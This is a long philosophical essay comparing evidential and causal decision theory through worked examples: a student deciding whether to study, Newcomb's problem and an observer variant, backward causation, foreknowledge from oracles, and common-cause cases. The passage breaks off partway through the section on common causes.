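# Does rational choice depend only on how acts map to outcomes? Decision problems with causal and logical dependence

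## Acts, outcomes and the several mappings between them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts when it cares about the results and may be unsure what they will be. The agent is usually a person, though it can be a firm or a computer program. Philosophers, economists and statisticians share a picture in which each act leads to an outcome, or to one of several outcomes with certain probabilities, and a rational agent picks an act whose outcomes look best on balance. This picture suggests that nothing else can matter to the choice once the agent knows which outcomes go with each act and how probable they are.

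Rational choice may also depend on why each outcome goes with its act. The act may cause the outcome, someone may have predicted the act and arranged the outcome beforehand, or an earlier event may have caused both. Two copies of a single program may also give the same answer by logical necessity. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can ignore these differences. Part of the disagreement arises because "what goes with each act" has several exact meanings, which differ in the very cases that matter to the dispute.

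### The student's mistake

Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this student, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a numerical version of her problem.

Her acts are studying and not studying. The states are the ways the world might be that, together with an act, determine what happens. Here, the states are that she will pass and that she won't. An outcome is a description of the result that covers everything she cares about, and its utility is a number for how much she values it. A payoff matrix shows the acts, states, outcomes and utilities together.

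| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Pass, no fun (1) | Fail, no fun (−8) |
| Don't study | Pass, fun (5) | Fail, fun (−2) |

Not studying is better by 4 in the left column and by 6 in the right. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it is better in every state, so here not studying dominates studying. But the student's conclusion is absurd if studying helps people pass.

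To find the error she needs credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying. She should therefore study, though the two acts would tie if her credence in passing without studying were 0.3.

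Every cell of the student's matrix was correct, but she left out that the probabilities of the columns differ between the rows. A different exam could have the same matrix and call for the opposite choice. If an examiner passed 55 per cent of the candidates at random, studying would have an expected utility of −3.05 and not studying 1.85, and the student's first argument would be sound.

So a payoff matrix does not settle a choice, even when one row dominates. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, say an agent may rely on dominance only when the world can be divided into states whose probabilities do not depend on the act, and one act does better in every state. They trace the repair of the student's matrix to Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. Savage attached one probability to each column, which cannot represent both the student's 0.9 and 0.2. Jeffrey added a second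 table, with a probability for each state given each act.

### Two ways to depend on an act

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses of independence. Two propositions are logically independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is possible. They are probabilistically independent if supposing one true does not change the agent's credence in the other. One proposition is causally independent of another if the truth of the second has no influence on the truth of the first. The student's passing is logically independent of her studying, since she can study and fail, or not study and pass, but it is not probabilistically or causally independent of it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal decision theory (CDT) requires states that are causally independent of them. Proponents of each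 theory accuse the other side of repeating the student's mistake.

The evidential formula comes from Jeffrey. In a version that does without states altogether, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) · U(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and Cr(O | A) is the agent's credence in O on the supposition that she does A. Numerically, Cr(O | A) is her credence in "O and A" divided by her credence in A. Call the assignment of these probabilities to each act the evidential mapping. An act's score on it measures how welcome the news would be that one is going to perform the act.

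The formula contains no causal terms, which its defenders count as a merit because probability is better understood than causation. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. On Jeffrey's account of what makes a proposition desirable, the rule also amounts to choosing an act at least as desirable as any other available, and causal theorists have to deny that rational people always do this.

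The case against evidential decision theory starts from the difference between evidence and influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but it does not affect the next toss. An act can likewise be evidence for a state of the world without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the causal view that a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them.

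To track influence, causal theorists replace the conditional probability with something else. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed a proposal that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to the philosopher David Lewis six years earlier:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) · U(O)

The box-arrow stands for the counterfactual conditional "if the agent were to do A, then O would happen." Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses two sentences to illustrate the contrast. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is surely true, because Kennedy was shot, but "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is doubtful. To evaluate the second sentence, we keep the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, change the decision, and work out what would have followed. The causal mapping treats the agent's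 own acts in the same way, assigning each act probabilities of outcomes while holding the agent's credences about everything the act does not cause at their present values.

Lewis built the causal information into the states instead, in *Causal decision theory* (1981). His states are dependency hypotheses. Each one spells out, in full detail, which of the things that matter to the agent her present act would influence, and in what way. With K for a dependency hypothesis,

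EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) · U(A and K)

If the student is sure that studying never turns a pass into a fail, three hypotheses are enough. We assume that her credences in them are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and that her choice is no evidence about which is true.

| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

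Not studying no longer dominates, because studying has the higher utility in the middle column. The expected utilities are 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the same figures, because her credence that she would pass if she were to study is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and her credence that she would pass if she were not to study is 0.2. Evidential decision theory also gives these figures. The theories agree in ordinary cases, where the act matters to the outcome only by helping to produce it.

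The two causal formulas can disagree. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that they agree if, for every act, there is a definite outcome that would have followed it. That assumption may fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a bet on a coin toss costs $100 and has a prize of $1. The buyer would lose either $99 or $100. But if it is indeterminate how the coin would have landed, then neither "she would lose $99" nor "she would lose $100" is true. She gives both a credence of zero, so Gibbard and Harper's sum for the bet is zero, no worse than refusing. Lewis avoids this by letting a dependency hypothesis specify the chance of each outcome under each act. He thought such differences among causal theorists were mostly matters of emphasis and formulation, a view that Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding too ecumenical at the time.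 The choice of causal formula makes no difference in most of the cases philosophers argue over, so "the causal mapping" can refer to the whole family.

### Three exams

Two exams can have the same evidential mapping but different causal mappings. In the student's original problem, which we can call the revision exam, studying tonight raises her chance of passing. In the diligence exam, nothing she reads tonight can help, because the questions test what candidates picked up in lectures over the term. Students who paid attention in lectures also tend to study on the last evening. She cannot tell how much she absorbed, and she treats her choice tonight as evidence of this. Her credence in passing is again 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't.

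The evidential mapping has not changed, so neither has the verdict of EDT. She should study. The causal mapping has changed a good deal. Whatever she does tonight, her chance of passing is what it already was, and if she is at present evenly split on whether she will study, her credence in passing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. That is exactly the causal mapping of the exam that the examiner marks by lot. The expected utilities, for studying and for not studying, are these:

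| | Evidential mapping | Causal mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Revision exam | 0.1 and −0.6 | 0.1 and −0.6 |
| Diligence exam | 0.1 and −0.6 | −3.05 and 1.85 |
| Exam marked by lot | −3.05 and 1.85 | −3.05 and 1.85 |

An evidential theorist treats the diligence exam like the revision exam, while a causal theorist treats it like the exam marked by lot.

The figure of 0.55 depends on how likely the student thinks she is to study. If she came to think it 80 per cent likely, her credence in passing would rise to 0.76, and the causal mapping would change with it. This change doesn't matter here, because not studying stays ahead by between 4 and 6 units at any credence. But it causes real trouble for CDT in problems where the higher-ranked act changes as the agent makes up her mind.

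### The mapping thesis

The mapping thesis is the claim that rational choice depends only on which outcomes are paired with which acts. More exactly, suppose two decision problems offer an agent the same acts and, according to her beliefs, each act has the same outcome, or the same lottery over outcomes (a list of outcomes with their probabilities), in both problems. Then any act she may rationally choose in one problem she may also rationally choose in the other.

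"Outcome" has to be taken broadly, or the thesis is trivially false. A student who would be proud of a pass she had earned but indifferent to one she drew by lot faces different outcomes in the two exams, so her choices may unsurprisingly differ. But if every difference in how a result came about made it a new outcome, no two decision problems would share a mapping, and the thesis would be true but empty. The contested cases avoid both difficulties by specifying what the agent wants, usually money, and stipulating that she cares about nothing else.

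The phrase "by the agent's own beliefs" matters just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports it as standard thinking that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses, though it notes that the view has critics. Under the corresponding norm, we judge her choice by what she believed, not by what was true. Suppose miners are trapped in one of two shafts and a rescuer does not know which. Given all the facts, the best act is to block the shaft they are in, but given what the rescuer knows, it is arguably to block neither. A mapping in the thesis always reflects what the agent believes. If a student wrongly thinks that last-minute study is useless, her problem is the diligence exam, even though revising would improve her result in the exam she sits tomorrow.

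Uncertainty about causes enters the causal mapping in the same way, as another credence. Suppose the student is unsure whether she faces the revision exam or the diligence exam. On the figures above, studying gains her 0.7 in the first and loses her 4.9 in the second, so under CDT she should study only if she is more than 87.5 per cent confident that revision works. Under EDT she does not need to know which exam she faces, because both have the same evidential mapping.

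Work on predictors and programs has produced two further mappings. The decision-type mapping assigns to each possible decision the lottery that any agent who would make it will receive, however she reaches it. It suits Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box or leaves it empty, depending on its forecast of the agent's choice. The policy mapping assigns a lottery to each complete plan, which specifies what to do on each possible observation and is evaluated before any observation comes in. Functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent should choose as if fixing the output of her decision function wherever anything computes it, uses plans of this sort. Some problems, such as the diligence exam, have no decision-type mapping. A student who ignored the lectures and studies tonight to win a bet makes the same decision as her attentive neighbour but has much poorer prospects.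 When outcomes depend on the agent only through what she decides, a decision-type mapping exists and the problem is decision-determined.

### Which mapping counts

EDT computes its verdict from only the evidential mapping and the agent's utilities, so it gives the same verdict on any two problems with the same evidential mapping. It therefore satisfies the thesis on the evidential reading. CDT satisfies it on the causal reading for the same reason. Each theory violates the thesis on the other's reading, as the three exams show. CDT gives different verdicts on the revision and diligence exams, which share an evidential mapping, and EDT gives different verdicts on the diligence exam and the exam marked by lot, which share a causal mapping.

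Nobody in the main dispute has to reject outright the thesis that rational choice depends only on how acts map to outcomes, so asserting it does not amount to taking a side. When Schmidtz and Wright write that "just knowing the numbers (utilities, probabilities) isn't enough", they reject the evidential reading. The numbers they have in mind are conditional probabilities, and they want to add whether the act influences the state. The causal mapping includes that information in the probabilities, which makes the numbers sufficient again. Arbital likewise takes the central question of decision theory to be how an agent should condition her probabilities on her possible decisions.

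One can use both mappings instead of choosing between them. Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers, once suggested averaging the evidential and causal expected utilities. With equal weights, the average favours studying in the revision exam and not studying in the diligence exam, so the evidential reading of the thesis fails. If failing is made 7 units worse in every cell where it occurs, studying becomes the better act by 0.35 in the diligence exam but is still the worse act by 4.9 in the exam marked by lot, so the causal reading fails too. An averager satisfies the thesis only for the two mappings taken together, because she has to know both what her act indicates and what it brings about.

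A case in which one mapping plainly gives the wrong answer would decide the matter, and both sides claim to have such cases. Lewis held that Newcomb's problem and its relatives show that the noncausal theory, though simple, is sometimes wrong. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, agrees that those cases support CDT, but he thinks that examples due to Arif Ahmed support EDT and that we need a new account to get all the cases right.

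## Money placed before the choice by a predictor, or after it by an observer

Philosophers most often use Newcomb's problem to show how the evidential and causal mappings can differ. William Newcomb, a physicist, devised it in 1960. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules but not the forecast, and she cares only about money.

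Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. He asked readers to imagine a being that had often predicted their choices and, as far as they knew, had never been wrong. To make the problem easier to compare with others, suppose that the predictor is right about 90 per cent of the people who take one box and 90 per cent of the people who take both. An overall success rate of 90 per cent would not be enough, because if nine people in ten took one box, a predictor could achieve that rate by forecasting one-boxing for everybody. Every opaque box would then contain the million, and anyone who took both boxes would leave with $1,001,000.

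### The two calculations

One way to set out the problem is with columns for whether the forecast is right.

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, the evidential expected utilities are 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000 for taking one box and 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000 for taking both, so EDT favours one box. If the predictor's accuracy is p, taking one box has expected utility 1,000,000p and taking both has 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), so EDT favours one box whenever p is above 0.5005.

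The case for taking both starts from different columns.

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the box. If q is her credence that the million is there, the causal expected utility is 1,000,000q for one box and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for both. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both has q = 0.5, which gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both.

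Both matrices are accurate, and each side uses the columns that its own theory permits. Whether the forecast is right is probabilistically independent of her choice, since the accuracy is 90 per cent whichever option she takes, but it is not causally independent, since her choice makes the existing forecast right or wrong. Whether the million is in the box depends on her choice probabilistically but not causally.

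In 1974 Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column over to Nozick for *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a report on readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured taking one box, 37 favoured taking both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up. Many one-boxers objected that the predictor would have foreseen the choice of anyone who found the dominance argument convincing. Nozick answered that a two-boxer accepts this, expects to leave with only $1,000, and still thinks it best to take both. The physicist Mohan Kalelkar wondered, by analogy with an electron passing through two slits, whether the opaque box is definitely full or definitely empty before the chooser opens it. Nozick replied by imagining that the box has a transparent far side and that someone has been staring through it for a week. He could not see how this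 would change the decision.

### An observer in place of the predictor

Suppose instead that there is no predictor, and the opaque box is empty when the agent chooses. An observer watches her choice from a distance. Before she opens the box, the observer puts in the million if she appears to have taken one box and nothing if she appears to have taken both. The observer misreads either choice one time in ten.

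If she takes one box, she has a 0.9 probability of $1,000,000 and a 0.1 probability of nothing. If she takes both, she has a 0.9 probability of $1,000 and a 0.1 probability of $1,001,000. These lotteries are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so the two games have the same evidential mapping, and the expected utilities are again 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both.

Nobody recommends taking both boxes when the observer places the money after the choice, because taking both would very probably keep the million out. An agent who reasons that both boxes are worth $1,000 more whether or not the observer puts the million in is making the same mistake as the exam student.

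Lewis's dependency hypotheses show how the causal mapping differs between the two games. Each game has two hypotheses, and the credences in the predictor's game assume an agent who is evenly split about her choice.

| What she can and cannot influence | Credence | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor: the million is there whatever she does | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor: the box is empty whatever she does | 0.5 | $0 | $1,000 |
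| Observer: would read either choice correctly | 0.9 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Observer: would misread either choice | 0.1 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

On the causal mapping, taking one box in the observer's game is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000, the same as on the evidential mapping. In the predictor's game, the causal values are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both.

For a causal theorist, the games differ in whether the choice influences the contents of the box, not in whether the money is placed before or after the choice. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) recalls Lewis's 1979 remark that the predictor might just as well forecast a choice the agent has already made. Suppose a technician scans the agent's brain today, she chooses tomorrow, and the technician fills the box the day after, using only the scan. The money arrives after her choice,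 but she has no influence on it, so CDT still favours taking both boxes. Now suppose a clairvoyant fills the box beforehand because of what she will later do. If that is possible, her choice influences the contents, and CDT favours taking one box. EDT favours taking one box in every version that keeps the 90 per cent accuracy.

### From the observer to the predictor

The pair of games gives one-boxers an argument with three premises.

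1. In the observer's game, it is irrational to take both boxes.
2. The predictor's game has the same mapping as the observer's game.
3. The mapping thesis is true, so problems with the same mapping call for the same choice.

It follows that taking both boxes is irrational in Newcomb's problem too.

Causal theorists accept the first premise because, by their own calculation, taking one box is better by $799,000 in the observer's game. They object that "mapping" must change meaning between premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is true of the evidential mapping but false of the causal mapping. They accept premise 3 for the causal mapping but reject it for the evidential one, so they don't have to accept both premises on any single reading.

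One-boxers can defend the evidential reading of premise 3 on the grounds that the agent wants money, has the same odds of getting it given each act in both games, and doesn't care how it gets into the box. The economist William Bamberger gave the causal answer in a letter to Gardner. He wrote that a one-boxer compares the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take both, when she should compare the two payoffs open to a given individual. Both comparisons favor one-boxing in the observer's game, so we can't tell from that game which of them makes one-boxing rational there.

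The argument dates from early in the public discussion of the problem. One of the column's correspondents, Robert Heppe, called Newcomb's situation "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly." Another described a case in which the agent acts first and an observer tries to communicate the choice to a mind-reader in the next room. Nozick replied that a clear case cannot settle a difficult one, because whatever makes the difficult case less clear may also be a reason to decide it differently. He held that anyone who offers the parallel must explain why one case is clearer without mentioning anything that could justify different choices. He accepted the same obligation for his own parallels on the other side, in which a choice is only a symptom of an inherited condition.

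The obvious explanation here is that the predictor has already placed the money and the agent can't affect it, which is the reason two-boxers give. A one-boxer could appeal to habit instead. In daily life the contents of a box hardly ever vary with what we are about to do, so people apply the dominance argument without checking the probabilities. This explanation would satisfy Nozick's condition if habit were the only support for the dominance argument, but causal theorists deny that it is.

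In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow attributes the appeal of one-boxing to an illusion of control, in which the agent controls what she has reason to believe about the money and mistakes this for control over the money. Gallow illustrates this with a simpler case. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, have the same contents. A predictor put $100 in each if the forecast was that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 in each if it was Righty. The agent is certain that the forecast is accurate. EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so an evidential theorist would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. CDT values the boxes equally. Gallow argues that a friend who could see into both boxes would think the $90 wasted, whether they held $100 each or $10 each.

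If an observer filled Lefty and Righty after watching the choice, a friend who looked beforehand would find them empty, and paying for Lefty would make sense. Causal theorists can therefore use the friend to draw a principled distinction between the games. An evidential theorist can reply that the friend has evidence the agent lacks, and that the agent must choose on her own evidence. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the friend would give the same advice whatever was in the boxes, so the agent already knows what that advice would be.

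The causal reading also depends on how we understand "if she were to take one box." Suppose a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep got up at 8 a.m. today. If he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. This is a backtracking conditional, which revises the past to fit the supposed act. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which supplies the example, accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditionals do not backtrack, but points out that their theory depends on the stipulation. On a backtracking reading, the predictor would have foreseen it if the agent were to take one box, and the two games would have the same counterfactual mapping. Causal theorists need a reason to rule this reading out when the agent deliberates, and they answer that she cannot influence the past.

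### When the agent does not know which game she is in

Suppose the agent is unsure whether a predictor has filled the box or an observer will, and her choice is no evidence about which game it is. In causal terms, one-boxing gains $799,000 in the observer's game and loses $1,000 in the predictor's. If her credence in the observer's game is s, one-boxing is better when 799,000s exceeds 1,000(1 − s), which is true for any s above 0.00125. A causal theorist should therefore take one box if she is more than 0.125% confident that she is in the observer's game. EDT recommends one-boxing whatever her credence.

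Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, made the case harder by making her choice evidence about who moves first. About half the time, the being who decides whether to fill the box moves before she does, based on a prediction. Otherwise it waits to see what she takes. A second being, the Metapredictor, has an excellent record of predicting both her choices and the first being's. It tells her that either she will take both boxes and the first being will move afterwards, or she will take one box and the first being has already moved.

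An evidential theorist takes one box and expects a million. Bostrom argues that a causal theorist cannot settle on a choice. If she expects to take both boxes, she should think that the first being will wait to see her choice before deciding whether to place the money, which is a reason to take one. But if she expects to take one, she should think that the money is already there, which is a reason to take both.

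The circle is lopsided. Suppose both beings are infallible, and let c be her credence that she will take one box. One box is worth 1,000,000 on the causal mapping, because either the million is there already or the first being would put it there on seeing her choice. Both boxes are worth 1,001,000c + 1,000(1 − c), or 1,000 + 1,000,000c. Taking both is better only if c is above 0.999, so a causal theorist should take one box unless she is almost certain that she will. Still, CDT leaves her without a choice that she can be certain of making and also endorse. This is a problem for CDT, but it does not establish that the evidential mapping is the right one. The problem arises because the causal mapping varies with the agent's opinion of what she will do, as it already did in the diligence exam.

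### Influence on the past

A causal theorist who believes that her choice affects the earlier prediction should take one box. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) favors taking both boxes against a human predictor who relied on statistics, but leans towards taking one against a genie or a genuine clairvoyant, for fear of backward causation. According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, the causal theorist James M. Joyce excludes such fears by definition, since he counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if the agent believes that her act will not affect the prediction.

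Other philosophers doubted that anyone could face the problem. J. L. Mackie said in 1977 that the game "simply cannot occur." *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt, 1998) tries to refute him with a story that breaks no law of classical physics. In the story, beings far smaller than any particle we know measure the particles of a player's body so precisely that they can compute what he will do for the next 24 hours. A day before he decides, they write a cheque too small for him to detect, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. He can then take an ordinary cheque for £1,000 or leave it to burn.

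Schmidt maintains that the player influences what the beings wrote. His test is whether, in the player's place, you would leave the £1,000 so that the million would already be there. If you would, he says, then in a practical sense you believe that you can affect the past. He grants that in other senses of causation nothing here runs backwards. That concession matters because the beings compute forward from an earlier state of the player's body, and that state leads both to the cheque and to his choice. The test also does little to show influence, since an evidential theorist would leave the £1,000 without believing that she affected anything. Schmidt does answer Mackie, but a much less accurate predictor would have been enough. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent, and the agent need only believe that she faces such a predictor.

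Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a version in which the choice affects the past. The mechanism that fills the box receives an accurate record, from the future, of how many boxes the agent took. Someone who decides on both boxes can get the million only by accident, for instance by fumbling and picking up just one. They think a causal theorist can still defend deciding on both, because it at least gives the agent a chance at $1,001,000, though they don't think CDT requires it. This defence is hard to accept, because deciding on both boxes nearly always results in taking both, and taking both causes the box to be empty. The causal mapping therefore favours one box, as it does in the observer's game.

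Nikk Effingham, whose 2020 book they criticise, argues that time travel can create causal dependence where we would not expect it. He points out that nobody should bet, even at odds of ten million to one, that a time traveller will kill his own grandfather in 1930, because this is impossible and something would stop him, however unlikely. Effingham concludes that when we ask what would happen if an agent acted a certain way, we should treat any possible course of events, however improbable, as closer to actuality than an impossible one. Suppose a spy could trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine, and only a very improbable virus could stop him. If the journey is impossible, the virus would strike if she tricked him and would not if she didn't. Whether it strikes therefore depends on her trick, although no physical process connects them.

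Effingham applies this to an archaeologist who reads in tomorrow's newspaper that a person with one thumb will find a statue she badly wants. Everyone else at the dig seems to have both thumbs. Effingham thinks that even a causal theorist in her position should cut off a thumb. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this needs a further claim, that if she cut off her thumb, she would find the statue and no other one-thumbed person would. Losing a thumb does not help anyone dig. The claim does follow if we hold fixed both that the finder has one thumb and that everyone else has two, but these facts already imply that she finds the statue. She could then put the shears down and expect to lose a thumb some other way. I think the reply succeeds against the statue case, but it does not affect the grandfather case.

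### News from the future

In the archaeologist's case, the agent herself has news from the future. Gallow calls a belief foreknowledge if it is about future events and those events cause it. In a 2012 paper that Bourne and Caddick Bourne examine, Huw Price uses such news to argue that causal theorists already reason like evidential theorists.

Price's first case is a bet on a fair coin that pays £100 if the agent backs heads and wins, and £50 if she backs tails and wins. Going by the coin's even chances, a bet on heads is worth £50 and a bet on tails £25. But Satan, who can see the future, tells her that when she bets on this coin it lands tails about 99 per cent of the time. If this holds whichever way she bets, heads is worth £1 and tails £49.50, and Price thinks she should clearly back tails. In his second case, an opaque box contains £1,000,000 if a coin lands tails and nothing if it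 lands heads, and a transparent box contains £1,000. Satan says that the coin lands tails for 99 per cent of the people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99 per cent of those who take both. EDT then values taking one box at £990,000 and taking both at £11,000.

According to Price, a causal theorist who lets Satan's news override the known chances in the first case has no good reason to ignore it in the second. He proposes that causal dependence is the kind of probabilistic dependence that an expert evidential decision-maker would rely on. On this proposal, taking one box raises the chance of tails, and in Newcomb's problem it affects the money. The causal and evidential mappings would then coincide, and premise 2 of the argument from the observer would be true of both.

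Gallow's treatment of foreknowledge suggests a solution that does not require a new account of causation. Suppose an oracle tells an agent that a fair coin will land tails, and she can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 on heads. If we evaluate the bet by the coin's 50 per cent chance, it is worth $25, and CDT recommends a bet that she knows she will lose. Gallow's remedy is to hold fixed whatever her choice doesn't influence, including both the coin's chances and how it actually lands. The bet is then worth −$50. By the same rule, she should back tails in Price's first case, because she is almost certain of tails however she bets. In the second case she should take both boxes, because the coin will land the same way whichever she takes. The cases differ in whether her credence in tails varies with her act, but a causal theorist can take account of what Satan tells her in both. Bourne and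 Caddick Bourne propose a harsher response, that she ignore Satan and go by the chances even in the first case, but Gallow's rule makes this unnecessary.

Christopher Hitchcock proposed a theory that agrees with CDT about predictors but departs from it when the agent has foreknowledge. Gallow tests it with an example about Christmas presents. Santa has given a toy to either the agent or her sister, and coal to the other. The agent has a decorative sticker to put on one of the parcels, and the oracle says that the parcel she puts it on contains the toy. Without the oracle's statement, she would think all four combinations of toy and sticker locations equally likely.

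An orthodox causal theorist first takes the oracle's news into account. This leaves two equally likely possibilities. Either her own parcel has both the toy and the sticker, or her sister's does. She then supposes that she puts the sticker on her own parcel. This doesn't move the toy, so her probability of having it is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if she supposes that she puts the sticker on her sister's. Hitchcock reverses the steps, so she first supposes that she puts the sticker on her own parcel, with the toy equally likely to be in either, and only then takes in the news, which makes her certain that she has the toy. If she supposes that she puts the sticker on her sister's, she becomes certain that she has the coal. On his theory, she should therefore put it on her own.

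Gallow objects that the sticker, like the choice of Lefty or Righty, has no effect on the prize. Someone who could see through the wrapping would think it foolish to pay for the sticker's placement. If he is right, it makes no difference whether the correlation comes from a reliable predictor or a reliable oracle, so long as the agent cannot influence the prize.

A case that troubled Lewis is harder for this approach. A knight learns from a crystal ball that he will survive tomorrow's battle, but not whether he will be wearing new armour. Buying the armour would raise his chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.99 but leave him a pauper. In a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, Lewis said he had no idea whether the knight should buy it and saw excellent reasons both ways. Gallow's rule of holding fixed what the choice does not influence does not settle the question, because the armour does influence survival.

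### Whether the story leaves something out

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, claim that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games and that Newcomb's story does not settle which. Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. Their joint probability can be factored in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g)

In the one-boxer's game, the predictor sets P(g | y), which is the accuracy for each choice, and the agent sets P(y). In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets P(g), and the agent sets P(y | g) and makes it the same for every prediction. Wolpert and Benford prove that the predictor's power in the first game conflicts with the agent's power in the second. Suppose the accuracy is 0.9 for either choice and the agent takes one box with probability 0.5. Then she takes one box in 90 per cent of the cases where the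 predictor expected it and in 10 per cent of the others, so her choice is not independent of the prediction. It can be independent only if she is certain to take one box or certain to take both. They argue that the answer is unique once we specify which game is being played.

This analysis has no time variable, and they infer that the timing of the prediction is irrelevant. The "prediction" could come after the choice, and the algorithm could even observe the choice directly. In that reversed game, a two-boxer would have to believe she can hide her choice from the observer, so that the observer can only guess at random.

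Wolpert and Benford are right about timing, as Lewis's late forecast already suggested, but their two-boxer differs from the one in the philosophical dispute. Nozick's two-boxer expects to find the opaque box empty, and Bourne and Caddick Bourne note that one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about what each will probably receive. Nozick's two-boxer can accept that the prediction is correlated with her choice and attribute the correlation to an earlier state of her brain that influences both. A model with only two variables cannot include that state. Wolpert and Benford count it as an advantage that they avoid the controversial notion of causality, but without it they cannot represent what she believes, or why she would behave differently with an observer.

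Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers make different counterfactual assumptions. A two-boxer assumes that the prediction would have been the same had she chosen otherwise, while a one-boxer assumes that the predictor would have foreseen the other choice. They consider both assumptions rational and insist that the one-boxer's involves no causal influence on the past. Slezak, in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports that by 2004 Jeffrey, the founder of evidential decision theory, no longer regarded Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem and compared it to Escher's endless staircase.

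Some versions of the story leave out probabilities that matter, such as the accuracy for each choice separately. We can supply them and add that the agent has no influence on the contents of the box. One-boxing then has an expected utility of 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000 on the evidential mapping, while two-boxing is better by $1,000 on the causal mapping. The two sides still disagree about which mapping to act on. The conflict between the counterfactuals doesn't point to a missing fact about the boxes either. The two assumptions in Fourny et al. correspond to the two ways of reading "if she were to take one box," and an evidential theorist can recommend one-boxing without relying on either.

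## A gene that causes both the choice and the bad outcome

Causal theorists answer the observer's game with a parallel case of their own. In it, an earlier cause makes people more likely both to choose an act and to suffer some harm, although the act does not cause the harm. Choosing the act is therefore bad news. Causal theorists think it would plainly be silly to avoid the act for that reason, and they infer that taking only one box is silly too.

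Nozick gave the first examples alongside Newcomb's problem. In one, a man doesn't know which of two men was his father. One carried a fatal hereditary disease and an inherited tendency to choose intellectual work, and the other carried neither. The son would rather be an academic than a professional athlete, but choosing the academic life is evidence that he has inherited the disease. Nozick thought it absurd to choose sport for that reason.

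Gibbard and Harper's example is King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife. In Yudkowsky's retelling (*Timeless Decision Theory*, 2010), charismatic rulers rarely send for other people's wives and rarely lose their thrones, while uncharismatic rulers often do both. Solomon knows that sending for the wife doesn't provoke revolts. People overthrow uncharismatic rulers because of their ignoble bearing.

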